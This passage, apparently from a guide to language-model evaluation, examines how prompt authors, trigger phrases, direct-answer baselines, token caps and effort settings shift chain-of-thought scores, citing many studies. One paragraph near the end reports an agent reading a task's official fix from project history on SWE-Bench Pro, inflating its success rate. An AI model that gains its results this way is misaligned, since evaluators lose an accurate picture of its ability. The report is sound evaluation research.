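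Wei and colleagues also tested whether writing more text was enough to raise scores. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with answer-only examples and 14.3% with examples that showed the reasoning before the answer. It scored 6.4% when the examples had a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. So the gain depended on writing out the reasoning before the answer.

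### How far the score moves with the author

Three of the paper's co-authors, labelled A, B and C, independently wrote worked examples for the same questions. Their only guidance was to give the steps that led to the answer. The results below are for LaMDA, except those for robot planning, which are for PaLM.

| Accuracy, in per cent | Answers only | Author A | Author B | Author C | Spread between authors |
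|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 6.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 3.3 |
| SVAMP word problems | 29.5 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 2.3 |
| ASDiv word problems | 40.1 | 46.6 | 46.5 | 48.7 | 2.2 |
| MAWPS word problems | 43.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 2.2 |
| Working out dates | 21.5 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 | 1.9 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 59.5 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 81.1 | 10.4 |
| Planning a robot's actions | 80.8 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 6.7 |
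| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 | 9.4 |
| Tracking coin flips | 49.0 | 99.6 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 28.2 |

Every author's examples beat the answer-only ones on every task, so the conclusion that reasoning helped these models doesn't depend on who wrote the examples, but the size of the benefit does. In the coin task, where the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't, A's examples added 51 points to a score near chance, and C's added 22. On GSM8K, the authors' results differ by only three points, but the gain with C's examples was still 42% larger than with A's.

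Some of this spread is noise. The robot task has only 120 questions, so 6.7 points is a difference of eight questions. On coin flips, C's score had a standard deviation of 11 points when the same examples appeared in different orders. The table averages over five orders, which reduces that noise but doesn't remove it.

Wei and colleagues also drew three sets of examples from the GSM8K training data, where crowd workers had written the solutions. They chose only problems of one or two steps, to keep the comparison with the co-authors' examples fair. LaMDA scored between 12.6% and 12.7% on GSM8K with these sets, slightly below its score with any co-author's examples.

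"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports the largest effect of who wrote the worked examples only in an appendix. The task was to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best but could not write examples that enabled the model to solve it, while a third wrote examples with which the model solved it perfectly. Without the third co-author, the paper might have reported that the model couldn't reverse a list.

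### Trigger phrases

A bare instruction contains no method for solving the problem, but its wording is still somebody's choice. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. These are ten of the results, including the score with no phrase at all:

| Kind of phrase | Phrase | Accuracy, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages reasoning | "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
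| Encourages reasoning | "First," | 77.3 |
| Encourages reasoning | "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| Encourages reasoning | "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
| Misleading | "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| Misleading | "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7 |
| Misleading | "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3 |
| Irrelevant | "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5 |
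| Irrelevant | "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1 |
| None | | 17.7 |

The nine encouraging phrases averaged 67%. The well-known "Let's think step by step" scored highest, 12 points above that average and 21 points above "Let's think" alone. The irrelevant phrases did no better than no phrase, so adding just any words before the answer isn't enough. A low score on the phrase requesting an incorrect answer may only mean that the model followed the instruction.

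The second phrase, which is used to get the final answer, can matter more than the first. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, Kojima and colleagues reported that step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% when the second phrase was tailored to the answer format. When they used a plain "The answer is" instead, the score was 54.3% without step-by-step reasoning and 52.3% with it. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects a failure to get a usable yes or no from the model.

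### Teaching a method or triggering one

Worked examples might teach a model the method of the person who wrote them, as Wang and Zhou concluded for complex, artificial tasks, or they might only trigger reasoning the model could already do. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by damaging the examples and measuring the effect on the score.

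In one example from Wang and colleagues, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 to 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. A scrambled version puts the steps in the wrong order, so that totals appear before the numbers they come from. In an irrelevant version, Leah's question is followed by a calculation about how long Patricia needs to grow her hair, with different numbers.

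| Examples given to text-davinci-002 | Accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Scrambled reasoning | 23.1 |
| Irrelevant reasoning | 11.0 |

When the model got a question right after seeing invalid examples, it had almost always reached the answer by sound steps, so it had not imitated the faulty logic. It did imitate the irrelevant examples. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the replies to them, and 15 were about something other than the question. They conclude that the model had learned to reason about such problems before it saw the prompt, and that the examples mainly show that a reply should be a series of ordered steps about the question.

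This is good evidence for triggering, though valid reasoning mattered more than their summary suggests. They say that invalid examples preserve over 80% of the performance, but that figure includes the 15 points the model scored without any reasoning. Of the 33 points that valid examples added, invalid ones kept 24, or 73%. The model answered 134 questions correctly only with valid examples and 62 only with invalid ones, so the nine-point loss is far larger than chance would explain.

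The result also may not hold for tasks less familiar than word problems. For the coin and last-letter tasks, Wei and colleagues say that their examples already contain a perfect solution structure, which the model only has to repeat with new names. Such examples come much closer to teaching the model how to do the task. This may also be why it mattered more who wrote the examples for these tasks than for word problems, although the 10-point spread between writers on sentences about sport doesn't fit this explanation as well.

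On the same task, prompting can teach one model a method and trigger a method that another model already has. Kojima and colleagues' bare instruction raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four words. The instruction contains no method, so the model must have had one already. Running the bare instruction alongside the worked examples is therefore an easy way to check for triggering. Any gain from the instruction alone did not come from an author's solution. Any further gain from the examples could come from the method, the format or both.

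An elicitation method can also greatly understate what a model can do. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when the example it was given showed only the answer, and averaged 32% when the example decoded the word letter by letter. When they replaced the letters with numbers, so that decoding became simple arithmetic, GPT-4 was almost perfect. The number version is strictly a different task, but it requires the same procedure, so GPT-4 could carry out that procedure. An evaluator who had tested only letters would have had little reason to think so.

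### Which tasks gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compiled 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, of prompts that asked for a chain of thought with prompts that asked for a direct answer. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On the other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

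They then tested 14 models on 20 data sets and found the same pattern. The largest gain was 67 points on GSM8K, while scores on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension improved little or not at all. MMLU scores did improve, but as much as 95% of that gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

In the three categories where little benefit was expected, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and data set still showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and its harder successor, mostly because of mathematical questions. Others were on StrategyQA, which was designed to reward breaking a question into steps.

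To find out why mathematics and logic benefit, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from calculation. They had models write a plan first. For mathematics problems, the plan was a short program. Models that answered straight from the plan got only a small part of the benefit, while those that worked through it step by step got most of it. Running the program on a computer worked even better. So writing out the steps seems to help models mainly by letting them keep track of intermediate results, and a model that can run code needs the steps less.

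In some mathematical subjects, asking for step-by-step reasoning helps only a little. *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, gave ten non-reasoning models a step-by-step instruction. Many improved, but generally not by much. The paper's explanation is that these problems need long theoretical derivations, which models have to learn in training.

Reasoning can also lower scores. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Kojima and colleagues' instruction reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model picked the expected answer, a child's room, when it answered directly. With the instruction, it reasoned that a child's room is in a house and chose "house", which is arguably also correct. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* found greater harm in tasks where deliberation also hurts people's performance, such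 as learning statistical regularities without being told about them, recognising images and classifying items under a rule with exceptions.

In these comparisons, the model may reason in its supposedly direct answer, which would make the gain from step-by-step reasoning look too small. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons.

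### Models that reason without being asked

Asking models to reason step by step has made less difference as developers have trained them to show their working. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found that models from December 2023 improved when given this instruction. The instruction had much less effect on the accuracy and reply length of later models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the instruction, the 2024 models wrote about a hundred times as much as the 2023 ones.

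Worked examples in a prompt can now lower a model's score. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K: Mathstral, which is tuned for mathematics; Qwen2.5, a general model with strong reasoning results; and Llama 3.1, a general model without special reasoning training. The examples were either human-written solutions from the training data or correct solutions that the model itself had written. Scores with examples are averages over ten random selections of examples.

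| Accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Eight human-written examples | Eight examples by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 75.8 |

Mathstral scored 11 points lower when given human-written examples, but almost no lower when given its own solutions as examples. This fits Pushkin and colleagues' explanation that the model does worse when it has to adapt to somebody else's style. Llama still needed prompting and gained 14 points from the instruction. The paper's text overstates the harm to Qwen, giving 83.4% as Qwen's best score with human-written examples. The paper's table lists 87.6% with four examples, only a point below Qwen's score with the question alone.

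The scoring rule mattered more than any of this. With a single human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the researchers searched its reply for the data set's answer marker and 86.9% when they asked it to state the final number.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan et al., 2025) found a similar error in widely used evaluation software. For GSM8K, the software took the last number in the reply as the answer, but models given no examples often put their answers in a box, as the prompt told them to. Worked examples looked useful because they taught the model the format the software expected. With the error corrected, adding examples to an instruction to reason step by step helped stronger models little or not at all. Even solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 rarely helped. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm, so these models seem to largely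 ignore the examples' content. Older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still gained substantially from examples.

With the newest models, evaluators may not be able to choose how to trigger step-by-step reasoning. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off.

### Practical choices

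For a model trained to follow instructions, it makes sense to try the bare question first and then add a short instruction. If the instruction doesn't help, the model was probably reasoning already or the task doesn't benefit from reasoning. Worked examples are more useful for base models, for small or old models, and for tasks where the evaluator wants the model to follow an unusual procedure. The examples should show reasoning unless the evaluator wants direct answers, because examples with answers alone can nearly stop a model from reasoning on its own.

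If the test needs worked examples, the evaluator shouldn't be the only one to write them. Several people can solve the same example questions without seeing each other's work or any scores. The model's own correct solutions can also serve as examples. This avoids a mismatch in style, but it requires practice questions with known answers and a model that can already solve some of them.

The number of example writers needed depends on how much scores vary between them. If scores with different writers' examples have a standard deviation s, the average over k writers has a standard error of about s/√k. For the three writers in Wei and colleagues' study, s is 1.7 points on GSM8K and 14.8 on coin flips. A standard error of 3 points or less would therefore take one writer on GSM8K but about 25 on coin flips. These numbers are only a rough guide because s is estimated from just three people. Three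 writers is a reasonable start. If their scores are more than a few points apart, adding a fourth will not help much, and reporting each writer's score is more informative than reporting the average.

Whichever method the evaluator chooses, another person needs the following to repeat the test:

- the full text of the prompt, including the examples and their order
- whether a trigger phrase was in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply
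- the rule or second prompt that extracted the answer
- who wrote the examples, and whether they had seen the test questions or earlier scores
- the score for each author or phrase, including the versions that the evaluator tried and dropped

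## Setting the direct-answer baseline and the reasoning budget

The gain from reasoning is a model's accuracy when it reasons in writing minus its accuracy when it answers directly, known as the direct-answer baseline. An error in the baseline changes the gain as much as an equal error in the accuracy with reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain of thought against one kind of baseline and 16.0 points against another.

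The evaluator also sets a reasoning budget, which is either a limit on the tokens the model may use for reasoning or an effort setting. If the budget is too small, a model that reasons well can score poorly.

### Asking for a direct answer or forcing one

Most evaluators get a direct answer with an instruction such as "Give only the final answer, without any working." The resulting accuracy is a requested baseline, but the model may ignore the instruction and reason anyway. To get a forced baseline, the evaluator starts the answer for the model and cuts the reply off after a few more words, which leaves the model almost no room to reason.

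Ariel and colleagues tested every model on every question in both ways, and also with the prompt "Let's think step by step". One question is which number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3, and the correct answer is 3/2. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model gave this response.

| Condition | What the evaluator did | What the model wrote | Length in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
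| Requested baseline | Asked for the final answer alone | An explanation that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then 3/2 | 84 | Correct |
| Forced baseline | Made the same request and opened an answer box in the reply | 10 × 3/2 | 12 | Wrong |
| Chain of thought | Asked for step-by-step reasoning | A longer solution, then 3/2 | 218 | Correct |

Chain of thought showed no gain over the requested baseline on this question, because the model had already reasoned in its "direct" answer, but it corrected the wrong answer given under the forced baseline.

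Ariel and colleagues compare the requested baseline to an A/B test of a product change in which the control group also gets the change. Of 20 published comparisons, 16 have this weakness. In those 16, the evaluators asked for the final answer, gave examples that showed answers without reasoning, or only posed the question, and did not restrict what the model wrote.

### How often models reason anyway

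The main experiment tested 29 open-weight models from five families, with up to 35 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Each condition ran under 24 randomly drawn templates so that the quirks of one template would not decide the result. In the forced baseline, a model could add at most 16 tokens.

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds the same 16 tokens, and use *w* for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. The average *w* was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models on GSM8K ranged from 0% to 100%, so the requested baseline was a direct answer for some models and ordinary reasoning for others.

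A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. A language model judge checked 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step, such as a calculation, that the question had not already stated. It found a step in 68% of the long answers on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. The other long answers mostly restated the question or added some other text. So *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. An evaluator can calculate it from answer lengths alone, without an answer key.

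The models reasoned more often on harder questions, where reasoning helps most. On MATH-500, requested answers that ran long were right 38% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were right 18% of the time and chain-of-thought answers 47%.

A stricter request reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Nearly every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it said "Do not show any working under any circumstances".

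*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same persistence in larger models with their built-in reasoning mode switched off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions. Across six models, the share of such replies with explicit reasoning fell from nearly 100% to 62% when the prompt asked for the answer without reasoning. Average accuracy fell by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning mode could be fully disabled.

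The form of the question also affects how much reasoning the baseline contains. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as open-ended questions, where the model had to produce the number, and as yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer was right. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B showed visible inference on 87% of the original questions, 90% of the open-ended ones and 37% of the yes-or-no ones. An evaluator who compares the gains from reasoning on yes-or-no and open-ended tests is therefore using baselines that contain very different amounts of reasoning.

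### What changes with the baseline

Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from chain of thought, using two different baselines. Switching baselines changed which model gained more in about one pair in five (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard), while switching templates did so in only 4% to 8% of pairs. Some of the reversed pairs had nearly equal gains, but the order also changed for 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines.

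The figure of one pair in five is rough, because the models come from only five families and models in the same family tend to behave alike. Resampling whole families gave a range of 10% to 39% on GSM8K. Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, also showed reversals, in 9 of 45 comparisons.

The wording of the request alone can reverse a pair. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On GSM8K, changing this sentence reversed 13% of pairs under the requested baseline and 1% under the forced baseline. Reversals were more common under the requested baseline because the wording changes how often a model reasons. In every model whose *w* moved by at least 0.2 across the four versions, requested accuracy rose with *w*, while forced accuracy hardly changed.

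The choice of baseline can also reverse the measured effect of another technique. On GSM8K, five-shot prompting with answer-only examples lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points when models were asked for a direct answer, but raised it by 2.9 points when the answer was forced. When the answer was only requested, the examples cut *w* from 44% to 4%, and the lost reasoning reduced accuracy more than anything the models learned from the examples improved it. Forcing the answer had already prevented that reasoning, so the examples could not lower accuracy by stopping it.

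The choice of baseline affects claims about which models benefit from reasoning just as much. Ariel and colleagues tested one such claim, that larger models gain more, in eight model series whose members differ only in size. On MATH-500, gains rose with size in seven of the series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, they rose with size in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one.

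Stronger models gained more from chain of thought under the forced baseline, but much of that advantage disappeared under the requested one. On MATH-500, a model whose forced accuracy was 10 points higher tended to gain about 11 points more. When accuracy and gains were both measured with the requested baseline, a 10-point difference in accuracy corresponded to a 0.3-point difference in gain. Different baselines may partly explain why papers reach different conclusions about whether chain of thought favours strong or weak models.

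### Correcting for spontaneous reasoning

An evaluator who has only forced-baseline gains can estimate what the requested baseline would have shown. Let *C* be accuracy with chain of thought, *F* accuracy with forced answers and *R* accuracy with requested answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then

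R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and subtracting both sides from *C* gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

The gain over the requested baseline is the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by the share of answers that were short. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, on 398 MATH-500 questions. The model gained 16.0 points over the forced baseline and gave short answers 21% of the time. The formula therefore gives a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over the requested baseline. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9.

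A separate run, with 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, gave these results for the same model.

| Qwen4-Max | Share of long answers (*w*) | Gain over forced answers | Corrected gain | Measured gain over requested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

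The close agreement is partly due to the choice of model. All of the long mathematics answers from Qwen4-Max that the judge read contained reasoning, which makes the first assumption nearly true. In the median model of the 29, long requested answers on MATH-500 closed only 47% of the gap between forced answers and chain of thought. With a *w* of 0.43, such a model would keep about 80% of its forced-baseline gain (1 − 0.43 × 0.47), while the formula predicts 57%.

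The correction is more reliable for ranking models than for estimating the size of a gain. On MATH-500, the forced-baseline gains ordered 84 of the 406 model pairs differently from the requested-baseline gains before the correction, and 24 after it. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48.

No token limit separated bare answers from answers with reasoning on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Ariel and colleagues held this benchmark back until they had finished their other analyses. Its answers are often long names, so a bare answer can exceed 16 tokens, and only 20% of the answers over that limit contained reasoning. The researchers also tried a 64-token limit, but it caught only 13% of the answers that contained reasoning, because models could reason in fewer tokens.

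The formula would have done poorly on HotpotQA even with a perfect count. Chain of thought scored 0.9 points higher on average than requested answers and 1.3 points lower than forced ones, and multiplying a loss by a number between 0 and 1 cannot produce a gain. Where chain of thought adds almost nothing, other differences between the two baselines matter more than spontaneous reasoning does.

### Whether forcing disturbs the model

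The forced baseline can make the gain from reasoning look too large. Starting the model's reply for it and then cutting the reply short puts the model in an unusual situation, so it may answer badly because of the interruption rather than the lack of reasoning.

Lei and colleagues provide good evidence that this happens. They started the replies of four Qwen and DeepSeek models with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Average accuracy on open-ended questions was 33%, compared with 84% when the same models merely had their reasoning mode turned off. Losing the written reasoning could explain most of that drop. But on yes-or-no questions, the models had shown visible inference only about 5% of the time, and telling them not to reason left accuracy almost unchanged. Starting the reply for them still lowered accuracy by about 9 points. Since there was so little written reasoning to remove,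 most of this drop probably came from the forced opening itself.

The replies also support this. Some models left the box empty, failed to close it, or began working out the answer inside it, as the Qwen model did when it wrote 10 × 3/2. Others gave an answer, explained it and then corrected themselves. Lei and colleagues marked only the first answer, so a later correction didn't count.

The disturbance can also raise a score. When Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for only the answer on MATH-500, it gave short replies and scored 36%, but it scored 51% when they began its reply. The cause is unclear, but reasoning is unlikely to explain the gain, because the model wrote long answers to only 4% of the questions. Leaving this model out reduced the share of reversed pairs from 20% to 18% on GSM8K and from 21% to 18% on MATH-500, so the main finding doesn't depend on this model.

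For most of the 29 models, the effect seems small. In the median model, short requested answers and forced answers to the same MATH-500 questions differed by 0.1 points in accuracy. On GSM8K, the short requested answers were 3.4 points less accurate than the forced ones. An evaluator can make the same comparison for any model that gives enough short answers. A large difference in either direction suggests that the opening, the format or the cut-off is affecting the answers.

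The scoring rule needs the same check, because direct answers that it fails to recognize count as wrong and inflate the measured gain from chain of thought. A 125-billion-parameter Qwen model usually answered GSM8K requests with a bare number instead of the boxed answer the prompt asked for. Chain of thought appeared to add 85 points when only boxed answers were accepted, but 57 when bare answers were accepted too.

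### Which baseline to use

The choice of baseline depends on how the evaluator will use the measured gain. A company that will run its models with a request for short answers should measure gains against that request, using the same wording. Some of its models will reason anyway, and the company will get that benefit without asking for chain of thought. A researcher who wants to know what written reasoning adds should use the forced baseline, after checking that forcing doesn't disrupt the model's answers, because the requested baseline already includes some written reasoning.

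Using the wrong baseline can lead a team to give chain of thought to the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues consider a team that can use chain of thought on only a third of its models and picks those that gain most. If the team ranks models by their gains over a forced baseline but requests direct answers in use, it gains 13 points less per chosen model on MATH-500 than if it had ranked them by gains over a requested baseline. The best possible third gained 56 points. The opposite mistake reduced the gain by 2 to 3 points on the three main benchmarks.

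A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can use each baseline for half of its trial questions, which takes no extra model calls. On GSM8K, a mixed trial of 100 questions had a worst-case loss of 1.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the better of the two unmixed trials. The mixed trial also did best on the other three benchmarks, including HotpotQA. A mixed trial doesn't estimate either gain cleanly, so it is useful for choosing models but not for publishing a result.

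It makes sense for evaluators to report *w* alongside whichever baseline they use. On mathematics, a count from 50 questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the full run across models.

### Replies that run out of tokens

Most evaluations limit how many tokens a model may write. If a model reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning, its reply will be cut off or empty, and the scoring rule will usually mark it wrong.

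Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They tested each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort, except DeepSeek-Reasoner, which had no effort setting. They gave it budgets of 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens instead.

| DeepSeek-Reasoner's token budget | Invalid replies | Median error of the valid estimates |
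|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88.8% | 5.9% |
| 8,000 | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| 16,000 | 0.0% | 24.2% |

With 2,000 tokens, the model used up its budget on internal reasoning and usually returned an empty reply. An evaluator who counted those replies as failures would conclude that the model can barely do the task, while one who dropped them would conclude that it is about four times as accurate with the smallest budget. Hobor and colleagues attribute the low error to selection, since the model tended to answer the easier questions. Evaluators therefore need the larger budgets to measure how well the model estimates.

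Most invalid replies from the other models were refusals or requests for clarification rather than cut-offs, and about 25% of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were invalid at every effort level. An evaluator should therefore count cut-off replies separately. The provider's software often reports why a reply ended. Another sign of a cut-off is a reply that reaches exactly the token limit without a final answer.

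A token cap lowers scores most on hard problems, which need the longest reasoning. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with their built-in reasoning mode on and a cap of 30,720 tokens, then calculated what the models would have scored with a cap of 3,072.

| Average accuracy of eight models, in per cent | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning, cap of 3,072 tokens | 79.9 | 51.7 |
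| Built-in reasoning, cap of 30,720 tokens | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| Reasoning mode off, "Let's think step by step", cap of 3,072 tokens | 95.5 | 90.2 |

When both are capped at 3,072 tokens, built-in reasoning scores 38 points lower on MATH-500 than a simple instruction. Most of that difference comes from the cap, which is much tighter for built-in reasoning because it runs longer.

Even the larger cap cut off 12.8% of the MATH-500 replies. If the evaluator marked all of these wrong, the score without a cap would lie between the measured 85.5% and 98.3%, the score if every cut-off reply would have been correct. The prompted score of 90.2% falls inside this range, so the averages alone can't show which kind of reasoning is better. The models with few cut-off replies did better on MATH-500 with built-in reasoning than with the instruction.

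By the same calculation, an evaluator who wants to detect a difference of 3 points should raise the cap until well under 3% of replies reach it. Ariel and colleagues left one model out of their pilot comparison after it reached the 30,720-token cap in 83% of its replies. Reporting such a model as "did not finish" is more accurate than giving it a score.

### Scores at different effort settings

Many developers now offer an effort setting in place of a token limit. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the setting "guides the model on how much to think", and the available levels depend on the model.

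A higher setting often improves scores, but not for every model or task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. *CaveBench* (2026) asked OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini 200 six-step questions about physical apparatus shown in images. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tested models on the kind of data analysis large companies need.

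| Score, in per cent or points out of 100 | Low effort | Medium | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses, GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | | 95.6 |
| Word senses, Grok 4.3 | 93.1 | | 92.9 |
| Word senses, GPT-5 Nano | 77.0 | | 84.3 |
| CaveBench, Sol | 59.5 | | 74.0 |
| CaveBench, Gemini | 15.5 | | 8.0 |
| Argo-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| Argo-Bench, Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 |

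Some of these differences, such as Grok's loss of 0.2 points, are too small to interpret. But Gemini's fall on CaveBench, from 31 correct answers to 16, is more than chance would explain, regardless of how many questions it answered correctly both times. *CaveBench* suggests that extra reasoning can draw a model's attention to more details of an image, which it then misreads. The benchmark's results for single pieces of apparatus are much weaker evidence, because each piece has only ten questions. Sol's fall from 70% to 50% on one of them is a difference of two answers.

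Part of Qwen's decline on Argo-Bench may be another case of a model filling its context window, the total amount of text it can take in at once. All 65 runs that filled the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. Longer reasoning fills it sooner.

An effort label doesn't mean the same thing for every model. In the *Argo-Bench* experiments, requesting medium effort gave high effort on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and requesting either low or medium gave high effort on GLM 5.3 Flash. A table comparing models at "medium" effort would therefore mix different settings. The number of reasoning tokens each model used is a better guide to how much reasoning it did.

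There is also no one obvious setting for a leaderboard. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings for its capabilities index because it wants to measure the upper end of what the model can do. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* also ranks models at their best setting, but warns that the resulting gaps can reflect effort as well as ability. GPT-5.5 had four settings in that test, while most models had only one, so it also had more chances to get a high score by luck.

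Raising the effort level may change what a model does as well as how long it reasons. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science and two sets of programming tasks that models complete as agents, using tools over many steps. In one set, SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history could contain the official fix for the bug. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. An evaluator who saw only the original scores could have credited the model's reasoning for successes that depended on finding the fix.

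Sun and colleagues also found that models sometimes fail tasks at higher effort that they solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Each task ran only once per setting, and a split of eight to five is well within chance. When the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance. The Terminal-Bench result is a reason to repeat runs, but it doesn't show that extra effort made the model worse.

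An agent with its reasoning effort set to "none" can still do the work in additional steps, so this setting doesn't give a clean direct-answer baseline. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 steps with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort on programming tasks that it solved at every effort level. Running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

### Token budgets for long tasks

Long tasks can need far more tokens than published evaluations allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. They allowed 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with a typical published limit of about 64,000. They also let each model revise its answer many times, and replaced older parts of long runs with summaries so that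 the model could continue.

Scores on several benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), kept rising well past the usual token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this and related work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on programming tasks by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

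These budgets count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so reasoning may account for less than half of a 10-million-token run. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues also told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again, which makes the score closer to pass@k than to pass@1. They ran a second version without this feedback, which better indicates the performance that users without an answer key can expect.

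A fixed token budget is predictably biased against long tasks because it runs out on them first. AISI combined its own security tasks with software tasks from the research organisation METR, and found that the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete security tasks that take a person about 2 hours with 80% reliability, and with 50 million tokens the estimate rose to 14 hours.

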